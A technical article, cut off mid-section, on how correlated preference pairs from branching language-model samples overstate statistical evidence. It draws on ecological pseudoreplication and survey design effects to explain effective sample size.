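# Correlated examples and overstated evidence in preference data built from branching samples

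## How preference pairs are made from branching samples

Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers use them to train language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They do this because a model trained only to continue internet text often continues a question without answering it well. The basic record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A person or another language model can choose the better response, or an automatic check can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. The chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that both responses may be wrong, and that a model can still learn from the pair if the label correctly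 identifies the better one.

Public preference datasets hold hundreds of thousands of pairs but far fewer prompts, because their makers generate several responses to each prompt and pair them with one another. One popular way to generate the responses is branching, in which a model writes part of an answer and then continues it several times, producing a small tree of finished answers that all start with the same words. Pairs from the same tree resemble each other, so 28,000 of them may not support a claim as firmly as 28,000 unrelated comparisons would. This is mostly a statistical question, and ecologists and survey statisticians faced it long before anyone trained a language model.

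### From a preference to a training loss

Nearly all methods that learn from pairs start from the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response y to a prompt x a numerical reward r(x, y), and it makes the probability that one response beats another depend on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

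Nobody observes these rewards, so developers estimate them. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the developer takes a copy of the language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and trains this reward model on the pairs. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, each pair contributes

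−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of 0 costs 0.69, a margin of 2 costs 0.13, and a margin of −2, where the reward model has the order wrong, costs 2.13. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage.

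Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, removes the separate reward model. Their derivation begins with the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage, high reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model. For any given reward, the model π that best meets this goal has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

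r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over all possible responses. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out as soon as one subtracts the reward of one response from the reward of another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except that difference. The DPO loss for a pair is therefore

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

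The term β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward: a response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. Each pair's pull on the model is proportional to σ of the negative margin, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect. (When two responses share a prefix, its contribution to the margin cancels too, which matters a good deal for branching samples.)

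Both losses add up one term per pair. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the product is the correct likelihood of the whole dataset only if the labels are independent given the rewards. Theoretical work generally makes a stronger assumption. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat the data as triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, drawn independently from one distribution. Their results on what Bradley-Terry training recovers from unlimited data should still hold for clustered data, given enough prompts, because they concern averages over the distribution. Their bounds on the error that remains after n triplets don't directly apply to clustered data, because they require the n triplets to be independent draws.

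### Three ways to obtain pairs

The simplest scheme is independent sampling. The DPO paper describes sampling two complete responses to each prompt from the reference model and having people choose the better one. Each prompt therefore yields one pair.

A labeller who ranks K responses to a prompt implicitly compares every response with every other, which makes K(K − 1)/2 pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Their reward-model dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, which would make about 198,000 comparisons at four responses each and almost 1.2 million at nine. But all 36 labels for a prompt with nine responses follow from a single ranking. Ouyang and colleagues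 remarked that comparisons within one labelling task are "very correlated" and kept them together in training, a practice that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as typical.

Scores produce pairs in the same way as rankings. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts, drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one, and had GPT-4 score the answers. Four answers allow six pairs per prompt, or about 384,000 in total, and Cui and colleagues report 340,025. They had GPT-4 score all four answers to a prompt together to keep the scores consistent. This is a sensible way to reduce noise within a comparison, but a misreading of the prompt can then affect all six pairs. Lambert describes a sparser method that pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, which gives one pair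 per prompt.

In tree sampling, the responses themselves overlap. *CATPO* (2026) describes a regular tree, in which the model generates N candidate continuations at each reasoning step, then N continuations of each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. Siblings, which continue the same partial answer, share everything before the fork. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) built less regular trees in *TPO*. They started with 10,795 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems and had a model restart from intermediate steps of the correct solution, which added eight new solutions per problem for a total of ten. Ten solutions can form up to 45 pairs, compared with one in the original data.

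UltraInteract is a dataset of preference trees for mathematics, coding and logic problems. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) sampled one correct and one incorrect attempt at each problem. The correct attempt ends its branch, while the incorrect one continues into another turn, in which the model sees the result of running its code and a critique from GPT-4. This turn produces a new pair of attempts, again one correct and one incorrect. A tree has at most five turns, so a problem can give up to five pairs, and both attempts in the fifth pair follow the same four failed attempts.

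| Dataset | Prompts | Preference pairs | Pairs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 | 340,025 | 5.3 |
| UltraInteract, multi-turn pairs | 85,918 | 219,819 | 2.6 |
| UltraInteract, single-turn pairs added | 85,918 | about 460,000 | 5.4 |

The last two rows cover the same problems. Yuan and colleagues used the 220,000 multi-turn pairs for preference learning. They trained their reward model on those pairs plus 240,000 pairs of single-turn attempts from UltraInteract, which more than doubled the number of pairs without adding any prompts.

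The pairs are also spread unevenly across prompts, which an average does not show. In UltraInteract, the 8,495 coding problems without multi-turn interaction make up about a tenth of the 85,918 prompts but supply more than a third of the pairs (78,634 of 219,819). The prompt total is a sum over task types, and it counts mathematics with and without a Python tool separately. If some problems occur under both, there are fewer than 85,918 distinct problems.

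### Why branching became popular

Most of the recent work on trees comes from reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task (rollouts) and trains on the ones that succeed. Trees are attractive because branching takes less computation than generating every rollout from scratch. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies agents, which are models that use tools such as a search engine over several turns. A single agent rollout can run to thousands of tokens. The method generates a few complete rollouts, picks random intermediate steps, and continues from there. A branch from a random point requires generating half a rollout on average, so one full rollout plus three branches yields four rollouts for the computation of two and a half. Ji and colleagues say the method produces about 1.5 times as many samples for the same budget,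 depending on the shape of the tree.

The other attraction is feedback on single steps. If an agent makes ten decisions and then gets the answer wrong, we can't tell from the failure alone which decision was at fault. Siblings share everything before the fork, so a difference in their success points to what came after it. Ji and colleagues proved that, in the simple case where each continuation either succeeds or fails, comparing rollouts within a tree changes the model in the same direction as DPO on pairs of sibling steps, and only the weight on each comparison differs. Tree-based reinforcement learning is thus close to preference learning on sibling pairs, even when nobody explicitly constructs the pairs.

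The results are good, at least on the benchmarks these groups chose. With a quarter of the rollout budget, Ji and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model that outperformed training on independent rollouts. *TreeRL* (2025) reports more diverse and more effective responses than independent sampling at equal inference cost. Ji and colleagues caution that fewer trees with more branches give more rollouts but narrow exploration, because more of the rollouts share a prefix. Both observations can be true, and diversity presumably depends a lot on where the tree forks and how many separate roots it has. Saving tokens does not always save time. In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026), tree methods generally took more wall-clock time than parallel sampling with a comparable number of generated tokens, because no branch can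 start until the base rollouts are complete.

Training software usually flattens the tree into separate sequences, one per branch, and processes each independently, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Tree Training*. In one of their examples, flattening turns a tree with 83,000 unique tokens into 164,000 tokens. They obtained speedups of up to 6.2 times by computing each shared prefix only once.

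In *psRL*, Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) call each path from root to leaf in tree-structured training "a distinct training sample". Where the method also scores intermediate steps, they call every node "an independent training sample". They measured overlap as the percentage of prefix tokens in a batch that also occur in other samples. It was 54% for tree sampling with a search agent and 62% for a tree with step-by-step scoring in an industrial network agent. Ordinary rollouts by the same two agents already overlapped by 52% and 53%, so branching was not the main source of repetition there. Some of their other figures exceed 90%, but those come from cutting one long rollout into cumulative pieces, without any branching.

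Yu and colleagues use "independent" in a computational sense, to mean that the software handles each sample as a separate unit. The word is fine for that purpose, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the same count of "independent" samples in a statistical argument.

### A running example

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, a model independently writes two first halves of an answer, then completes each one four times. This gives eight responses per prompt and 8,000 in total. If all the halves are equally long, the ten halves for a prompt use as many tokens as five full responses, so branching produces 1.6 times as many responses as independent sampling would with the same number of tokens.

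The eight responses to each prompt form 8 × 7/2 = 28 possible pairs, or 28,000 across the 1,000 prompts. Each of a prompt's two first halves has four completions, which form six sibling pairs, so 12 of the 28 pairs share a first half. The other 16 combine completions of different first halves. Each response appears in seven pairs, and each pair shares a response with 12 of the other 27. All 28 pairs are usable only if the judge can rank any two responses. If responses are only marked right or wrong, a prompt with three right answers and five wrong ones gives 15 usable pairs, and a prompt with eight right answers gives none.

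Suppose now that a researcher wants to know how often a reward model, trained on other data, agrees with the labels in this dataset, and finds that it gives the chosen response the higher reward in 70% of the 28,000 pairs. The usual measure of the uncertainty in such an average is its standard error. For n independent observations with standard deviation s, it is

standard error = s / √n.

The formula comes from the variance of a sum, which equals the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance term for every two observations. When the observations are independent, all the covariances are zero. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 70% success rate, s is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. With n = 28,000 the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, and with n = 1,000 it is 1.45 points, more than five times as large.

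The 28 pairs from one prompt are built from eight responses, which share two first halves, so a prompt that is easy, or that the judge misread, can push many of the pairs in the same direction. Dividing by √28,000 as if the pairs were independent can make the result look far more certain than it is. Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication, and survey statisticians measure its size with the design effect.

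## What counts as one independent observation

The standard error formula needs a value for n, which in the running example could be 28,000 pairs, 8,000 responses, 2,000 first halves or 1,000 prompts. Ecologists face the same choice when they decide whether to count leaves, plots or lakes, and Hurlbert (1984) named the wrong choice pseudoreplication. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* defines it as testing for a treatment effect with "an error term inappropriate to the hypothesis being considered". The error term is the estimate of chance variation against which a test compares the apparent effect. When it is inappropriate, the usual reason is that the researcher applied each treatment to only one thing, or counted related measurements as separate replicates.

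In one of his examples, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves decompose faster at a depth of 1 metre than at 10 metres, and puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the 16 bags is a valid test of whether the two spots differ, but it can't show that depth matters, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much.

### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

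In simple pseudoreplication, each treatment has only one unit, and the researcher treats several samples from that unit as replicates. Hurlbert imagines a herbicide that has no effect on beetles. A researcher sprays half of a field, leaves the other half alone and counts the beetles in several one-square-metre samples from each. The halves already differed slightly before the spraying, with 52 beetles per square metre in one and 50 in the other. With 10 samples per half, a test at the 5% level finds a "significant" effect 9% of the time. With 100 samples it does so 42% of the time, and with 300 samples 88%. If the researcher instead assigns many small plots to the two treatments at random, the false positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are. Extra samples make the flawed test worse because they give a more precise measurement of a difference that has nothing to do with the herbicide.

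Suppose a preference-learning study trains one model with DPO and another with a rival method, compares the two on thousands of pairs, and reports a tiny p-value for the difference between the methods. Two runs of the same method also differ a little if they start from different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. With enough pairs, that difference would be statistically significant too.

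Temporal pseudoreplication is the same mistake made with repeated measurements over time. If one treated pond and one untreated pond are each sampled on four dates, there is still only one pond per treatment. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example in which ten rats, five per group, take a coordination test on three consecutive days. Counting all 30 measurements as independent gives 28 degrees of freedom (roughly, the independent data points left after estimating the two group means) and p = 0.045. Counting the ten rats instead gives 8 degrees of freedom, and the same test statistic then has p = 0.069. Someone training language models would make this mistake by evaluating several checkpoints from one training run (copies of the model saved at different points) and counting each as a separate run.

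Sacrificial pseudoreplication is closest to what happens with branching samples. The researcher has real replicates but pools their measurements, which discards the information about how much the replicates vary. Hurlbert's invented example asks whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, using four plots, two fenced against foxes and two open. The captured voles are 63% and 56% male in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% male in the other. Pooling the voles by treatment gives 61% against 44%, and a chi-square test on all 303 animals gives p < 0.05. But 227 of the 303 come from the one plot with 43% males. A t-test on the four plot percentages gives p ≈ 0.48.

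Preference pairs are grouped by prompt, much as voles in a field study are grouped by plot, so 28,000 pairs from 1,000 prompts are not 28,000 independent observations. Pooling the pairs can also weight prompts unequally. Suppose an automatic check marks eight responses to each prompt as right or wrong, and each usable pair contains one of each. A prompt with four right answers yields 16 pairs, while a prompt with seven yields only 7. The pooled accuracy therefore gives more weight to prompts of middling difficulty.

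Hurlbert reviewed 156 papers describing 176 experimental studies, most of them from the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 48 of the studies, or 27%. The rate was 48% among the 101 studies that used inferential statistics, the only ones in which the error was possible. It was most common where replication is hardest, occurring in half of the studies of small mammals compared with a tenth of those on freshwater plankton.

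Later surveys report very different rates of pseudoreplication. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, found it in 12% of 119 field studies from 1991 and 1992. Their first reading gave 29%, but the figure fell after they wrote to the researchers behind the suspect papers and reread the papers in light of the replies. Counts based only on published descriptions may therefore be too high. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46% and clearly valid replication in only 22%, and the rest gave too little information to judge. None of these surveys covers machine learning.

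### The unit depends on the claim

An experimental unit is the smallest thing that a researcher independently assigns to a treatment. In a study without assignment, the equivalent is the smallest thing that the researcher draws independently from the population. Lazic and colleagues distinguish the experimental unit from the observational unit, which is what the researcher measures, and from the unit that the claim is about. For genuine replication, they require the researcher to assign the units independently, apply the treatment to each one separately, and keep the units from influencing one another. Their rule of thumb is that the sample size is the number of units the researcher randomises.

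In preference learning there are at least seven candidates for the unit, and each is right for some claim.

| Claim | What counts once |
|---|---|
| The model usually continues this partial answer correctly | Response |
| For this prompt, opening with a plan leads to better answers | Prefix |
| On these prompts, the judge favours whichever response it sees first | Pair, if the order is random for each pair |
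| This reward model ranks responses to new prompts well | Prompt |
| People generally prefer the shorter answer | Annotator, and also prompt |
| Tree sampling produces better training data than independent sampling | Generated dataset |
| This training method is better | Training run |

When a researcher tests whether a particular reward model ranks responses to new prompts well, the uncertainty comes from the selection of prompts, so a firmer answer requires more prompts. The training run adds no uncertainty because the model already exists. A claim that one training method is better than another also requires several runs per method, because each method could have produced other models. With only one run per method, a researcher can learn a great deal about the two models from 100,000 test prompts and still know very little about the methods. Adding more prompts or more pairs per prompt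 won't help with that. If the claim is also meant to cover other training data, the runs need to use different datasets as well.

Some claims need replicates of two things, such as annotators and pairs. If three annotators label 10,000 pairs each, the sample still includes only three people, and a preference for short answers that all three share may not hold for other people.

The pair is the most contentious entry in the table. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for every pair to decide which response the judge sees first. The flips are independent, so by the rule of thumb each pair is one independent observation. Lazic and colleagues likewise count each period separately when a single mouse goes through several periods, each randomly assigned to a treatment. A published reply, *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, objects that treating those periods as independent can produce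 too many false positives if the claim is about mice in general. The right unit therefore depends on the claim. Coin flips for each pair support a conclusion about the judge's behaviour on these prompts, but a conclusion about prompts in general has to allow for the judge being more easily swayed by the order on some prompts than on others.

### The critique, premise by premise

Applied to the 28,000 pairs, the critique is that pairs from one tree are correlated, the analysis treats them as independent, and the claim extends beyond the trees in the sample, so the analysis understates the uncertainty. Each of these steps holds in many ordinary cases, but each can fail.

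Whether pairs are correlated depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose a software bug swaps the chosen and rejected responses in a random 3% of pairs, and a researcher wants to estimate that rate. Pairs from one tree share much of their text, but a swap in one doesn't make a swap in another more likely, so 28 pairs from a tree count as 28 observations. If the researcher instead measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels, the pairs can be correlated, because one misread prompt can affect all 28 and one badly scored response affects the seven pairs that include it. Coss (2009), in *Pseudoreplication conventions are testable hypotheses*, argued that researchers should check for non-independence instead of presuming it. That is fair, and a dataset with many pairs per prompt makes the correlation easy to estimate. But it is not safe to test whether clusters differ and pool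 them if the result is not significant, because, as Hurlbert pointed out, such a result may only reflect a small number of samples.

In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, Hurlbert insisted that pseudoreplication is "simply an error of statistical analysis and interpretation". Building 28 pairs from one prompt is therefore not pseudoreplication, and neither is training on them, since a training loss is not a significance test. A researcher can avoid the error by averaging the agreement within each prompt and computing the standard error from the 1,000 averages, the approach Hurlbert thought simplest. Leaving out the significance test does not always avoid the error, because Hurlbert also described "implicit" pseudoreplication, in which authors print error bars based on the wrong unit and discuss the differences as though they had tested them.

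In the same reply, Hurlbert corrected the first line of his 1984 abstract, which had implied that any test without replicated treatments is pseudoreplication. Such a test can be valid if, for example, a researcher trains one model at each of eight values of β, the DPO setting that controls drift from the reference model, and fits a straight line to the results. The scatter around the line estimates the variation between runs, even though no value of β is repeated. If the true relationship is curved, the scatter will overestimate this variation and make the test conservative.

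Some claims are only about the sampled trees. "The reward model agrees with 70% of the labels in this dataset" has no sampling error, because it counts every label. If a developer wants to know how often a model continues one particular half-finished answer with dangerous instructions, 1,000 separately sampled continuations are 1,000 independent observations, even though they share a prefix. But people usually report benchmark accuracy to show how the model will do on prompts outside the benchmark.

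The conclusion follows from the three premises only if the correlation also increases the variance of the particular estimate. Positive correlation does increase the variance of an average over all 28,000 pairs, but Lazic notes that correlation can make a p-value too high as well as too low. When a researcher compares two continuations of the same first half, the difficulty of the prompt affects both and largely cancels out of the difference, so an analysis that ignores the pairing can overstate the uncertainty.

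In another of Lazic's examples, a researcher takes ten measurements on each of two rats from a population whose true mean is 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Using each rat's average instead gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4, which contains the true mean but is so wide that it is nearly useless.

With 1,000 prompts and 28 pairs per prompt, the standard error is between 0.27 and 1.45 points if the correlation between pairs from the same prompt is zero or positive. The upper limit comes from dividing by √1,000, as if each prompt supplied only one pair. An average of 28 pairs varies less from prompt to prompt than a single pair does, so the standard error is below 1.45 points unless the 28 always agree.

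### The dispute over the concept

Some ecologists thought Hurlbert's warning did more harm than good. In *Logic of experiments in ecology*, Oksanen (2001) argued that the demand for replicates leads researchers to run small experiments on questions that only make sense at the scale of a landscape. On his account, a theory makes a prediction about every system of a given kind, so one treated system and one control, assigned at random, are normally enough to test it. Other researchers can repeat the experiment elsewhere, and a meta-analysis can combine the results. He also wanted researchers to use inferential statistics in unreplicated experiments, to show readers how well the samples represent the systems they came from.

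Hurlbert replied that two systems always differ. If the treatment does nothing, a test with enough measurements in each system will still almost certainly find a significant difference, and that difference has a 50% chance of being in the predicted direction. A proper test at the 5% level would falsely confirm the prediction only 2.5% of the time. This argument seems decisive for small effects. He also doubted that a meta-analysis could produce a reliable result from a large number of noisy experiments.

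Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, then conceded that the label is "entirely warranted" when researchers present the contrast from a sloppy design as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect. He continued to defend inference from effects too large to have another plausible cause. For example, the prickly pear cactus declined dramatically in Australia after the moth *Cactoblastis* was introduced, and people generally accept that the moth was responsible, even without a control or replicate. Hurlbert was closer to this position than the titles of their papers suggest, since he had himself praised unreplicated experiments on whole lakes that showed large effects and mostly did without significance tests.

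Oksanen's point also applies to large training runs, which can be as hard to replicate as lakes. If a new method raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, and repeated runs of the old method vary by about two points, a single run of the new method is good evidence of an improvement. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the gain relative to the variation between runs, and depends little on the number of test pairs. A one-point gain in a single run would not be good evidence, because it is within that variation.

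Schank and Koehnle attacked the concept of pseudoreplication in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*. In a talk abstract, *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank blamed the worry on misunderstandings of hypothesis testing, randomization and statistical independence. Koehnle and Schank (2009) argued in a follow-up, *An Ancient Black Art*, that measuring one fish in a pond provides no information about the size of the others, so the measurements are independent. Hurlbert (2010) answered in *Pseudoreplication capstone* that nobody can judge whether measurements are independent without first stating which hypothesis the data are meant to test.

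Hurlbert's argument is stronger, but the fish example is partly right. If someone already knows the average size of fish in that pond, the size of one fish gives no information about the next. But a large fish is informative to someone learning about ponds in general, because it suggests that the pond is rich and its other fish are large too. Branching samples can likewise be correctly called either independent or correlated. The model draws each continuation independently once the prompt and the first half are fixed, but across prompts, continuations from one tree resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

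A broader description of the error resolves much of the disagreement. Millar and Anderson (2004), in *Remedies for pseudoreplication*, call it a failure to incorporate "the true structure of randomness" in the data. The analysis should allow for variation in whichever of the prompts, prefixes, annotators and training runs would differ if someone repeated the study, often by including each as a random effect. Researchers then don't need to settle on a single true level of replication. They do still need to collect enough replicates, because modelling can't make up for missing ones. Lazic and colleagues warn that no analysis can repair the wrong choice of replicate afterwards, and with only one run per method, researchers can't estimate how much runs vary.

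In the running example, the standard error of 0.27 points is too small for a claim about new prompts if the reward model's successes cluster by prompt. The more strongly the pairs from one prompt agree, the more it understates the uncertainty. This doesn't invalidate the 70% figure or the decision to make 28 pairs from each prompt.

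## How much information correlated pairs carry

The standard error can be anywhere between 0.27 and 1.45 points, depending on how strongly pairs from the same prompt agree. Survey statisticians worked out this relationship long ago. Interviewing every member of a household is cheaper than visiting the same number of people at scattered addresses, but members of a household tend to give similar answers, so the cheaper survey is less precise for the same sample size.

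### The design effect

Take m observations from one cluster, each with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, known as the intraclass correlation. The variance of their sum contains m variances, one per observation, and m(m − 1) covariances, one for every ordered pair of different observations. Each covariance equals ρσ², so

Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

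Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's mean:

Var(cluster mean) = (σ²/m) [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With k independent clusters of this size, the variance of the overall mean is smaller by a factor of k. Writing n = km for the total number of observations, it comes to (σ²/n) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent observations would give σ²/n. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

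and it multiplies the standard error by the square root of that. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

The intraclass correlation is also the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, a paper on medical trials that randomise whole groups of patients, defines it this way. The two definitions agree because each observation is its cluster's average plus an individual deviation. Two observations from the same cluster share only the average, so their covariance is the variance of the cluster averages, and dividing that by the total variance gives their correlation.

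For the 28,000 pairs in the running example, m is 28, and the reward model agrees with 70% of the labels. The table shows how precise that figure would be at different values of ρ.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of pairs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28,000 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 22,000 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 2.35 | 11,900 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 4,400 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 14.5 | 1,900 | 1.04 |
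| 1 | 28 | 1,000 | 1.45 |

With 28 pairs per prompt, even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the effective sample size by more than half. The 28 pairs won't all be equally correlated, since some share a response or a first half and others don't. But Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula remains exact if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of observations in the cluster.

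A cluster of m pairs with correlation ρ has an effective size of m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.2, the pairs from one prompt can count as at most five independent pairs. Four pairs count as 2.5, 28 count as 4.4, and a thousand more would add less than one.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from logs of two Llama 3 models attempting each problem in two mathematics benchmarks up to 10,000 times. For correctness, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, because some problems are much harder than others. Ten thousand attempts at each problem therefore gave about as much information on the benchmark average as two independent observations per problem. Bay and Yearick recommend making about 1/ρ attempts per problem, or roughly two here, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

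The attempts at any one problem were nearly independent. In a separate log of five sessions, each with 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, Bay and Yearick estimated the correlation remaining after accounting for difficulty at about 0.0007. Every attempt can therefore be counted when estimating how often the model solves one particular problem, but the limit of 1/ρ applies when estimating its average over a benchmark.

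### Prompts with different numbers of pairs

Most preference datasets have more pairs for some prompts than for others. If cluster j has mⱼ observations, it contributes mⱼ variances and mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) covariances to the variance of the total. Adding these up over all clusters and dividing by what independent observations would give, the design effect becomes

1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ.

The size-biased mean, m̃, is the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen observation belongs to. If one prompt supplies 27 pairs and another supplies one, the plain mean is 14 but the size-biased mean is about 26, because nearly all the pairs come from the large cluster. Equivalently, m̃ = m̄(1 + CV²), where m̄ is the plain mean and CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by m̄. A review of medical trial design, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized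 trials*, gives the formula in this form because planners can often guess the mean and spread of cluster sizes before they know the size of each cluster.

The difference between the plain and size-biased means matters for UltraInteract, a dataset of preference trees. Its 8,495 single-turn coding problems average 9.3 pairs each, and the other 77,423 problems average 1.8. The plain mean over all problems is 2.6. The size-biased mean is at least 4.5, and higher if the number of pairs per problem also varies within each group, as it surely does. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, using the plain mean would equate the 219,819 pairs to about 150,000 independent ones, but the true figure would be at most 108,000. In a simulation with more uneven cluster sizes, from one to 16 observations, Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, found that using the plain mean made the predicted standard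 deviation of an estimate 29% too small.

The formula requires cluster sizes to be unrelated to what the researcher is measuring. Preference data can easily violate this requirement. For example, when an automatic check marks eight responses to a prompt as right or wrong, the number of usable pairs depends on how hard the prompt is.

If every cluster has one observation, the design effect is exactly 1, however much the prompts differ. This is almost true of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) grouped the votes by prompt and by the two models being compared, for pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. Over 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, and only one contained two. The median ratio of standard errors that allow for correlation within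 a prompt to ordinary standard errors was 1.000. The critique of branching samples therefore doesn't apply to prompts in this dataset, but it could still apply to voters, because one person can vote many times.

Lee also considered the case where all the votes on two models form one large cluster, as they might if something about the website biased every voter in the same direction. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% with 90% power takes about 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of 0.0001 among all the votes raises that to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/0.001, or 1,000.

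### Correlation within a tree

Two responses that share a first half tend to have more similar scores than two that share only a prompt. To model this, suppose each response's score is the sum of three independent parts, one for the prompt, one for the first half and one for the completion. In the running example, let prompts account for 30% of the variance in scores, first halves for 20% and completions for 50%. Two responses with the same first half share the first two parts, so their scores have a correlation of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Two responses to the same prompt with different first halves share only the prompt part, so their scores have a correlation of 0.3.

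Every response has three siblings with the same first half and four relatives with the other one. For the mean score of all 8,000 responses, the design effect is therefore

1 + 3(0.5) + 4(0.3) = 3.7,

and the effective sample size is 8,000/3.7, or about 2,160. Another way to get there is to divide each part of the variance by the number of times the researcher drew it independently:

0.3/1,000 + 0.2/2,000 + 0.5/8,000 = 0.0004625 = 1/2,162.

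This version shows where the uncertainty comes from and why adding completions would help little. Completing each first half eight times instead of four would double the number of responses to 16,000 but raise the effective sample size only to about 2,320. Unlimited completions would eliminate the third term and leave 0.0004, or 1/2,500, so the effective sample size would never pass 2,500. Unlimited first halves per prompt would raise that limit to 3,333, and going beyond that would take more prompts.

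Branching also looks less of a bargain on this measure. The ten halves for each prompt use as many tokens as five complete responses. If the model had written five independent responses per prompt, any two would have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 4(0.3) = 2.2, and the 5,000 responses would count as about 2,270. That is slightly more than the 8,000 branching samples provide. Under these assumptions, branching gives a more precise mean for the same tokens only if first halves account for less than a fifth of the variance within prompts, and here they account for two sevenths. (A comparison between siblings is a different estimate, and a shared first half can make it more precise.)

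These percentages are invented, but Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *SIPO*, a study of search agents, which look up documents before answering a question. In 512 trees, they grouped the finished answers by the ancestor they shared at each depth and estimated the correlation between rewards within a group. It was 0.385 at depth 1, 0.464 at depth 2, 0.550 at depth 3 and 0.594 at depth 4. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap (0.41 to 0.77 at depth 4), so these estimates alone only suggest a rise, but we would expect one if answers that split later have more in common.

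Fu and colleagues rightly do not convert these correlations into an effective sample size. Groups from the same tree share a question, so they are not independent clusters. The sampling method also chooses where to branch while the tree is growing, so the group sizes depend on what the agent has already written. It picks a step to which the model gave a low probability, returns to the point just before it and samples a new continuation. Early in training, the picked steps averaged 0.076 lower than their freshly sampled siblings on a standardised reward scale. In a different configuration of the method, two fresh siblings differed by only 0.001 on average. A design effect describes the extra variance from correlated observations, so it can't correct for this difference in means.

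It is tempting to use the amount of shared text as a stand-in for the correlation. Wang and colleagues define an overlap ratio for trees as

1 − (unique tokens in the tree) / (tokens after flattening it into separate sequences).

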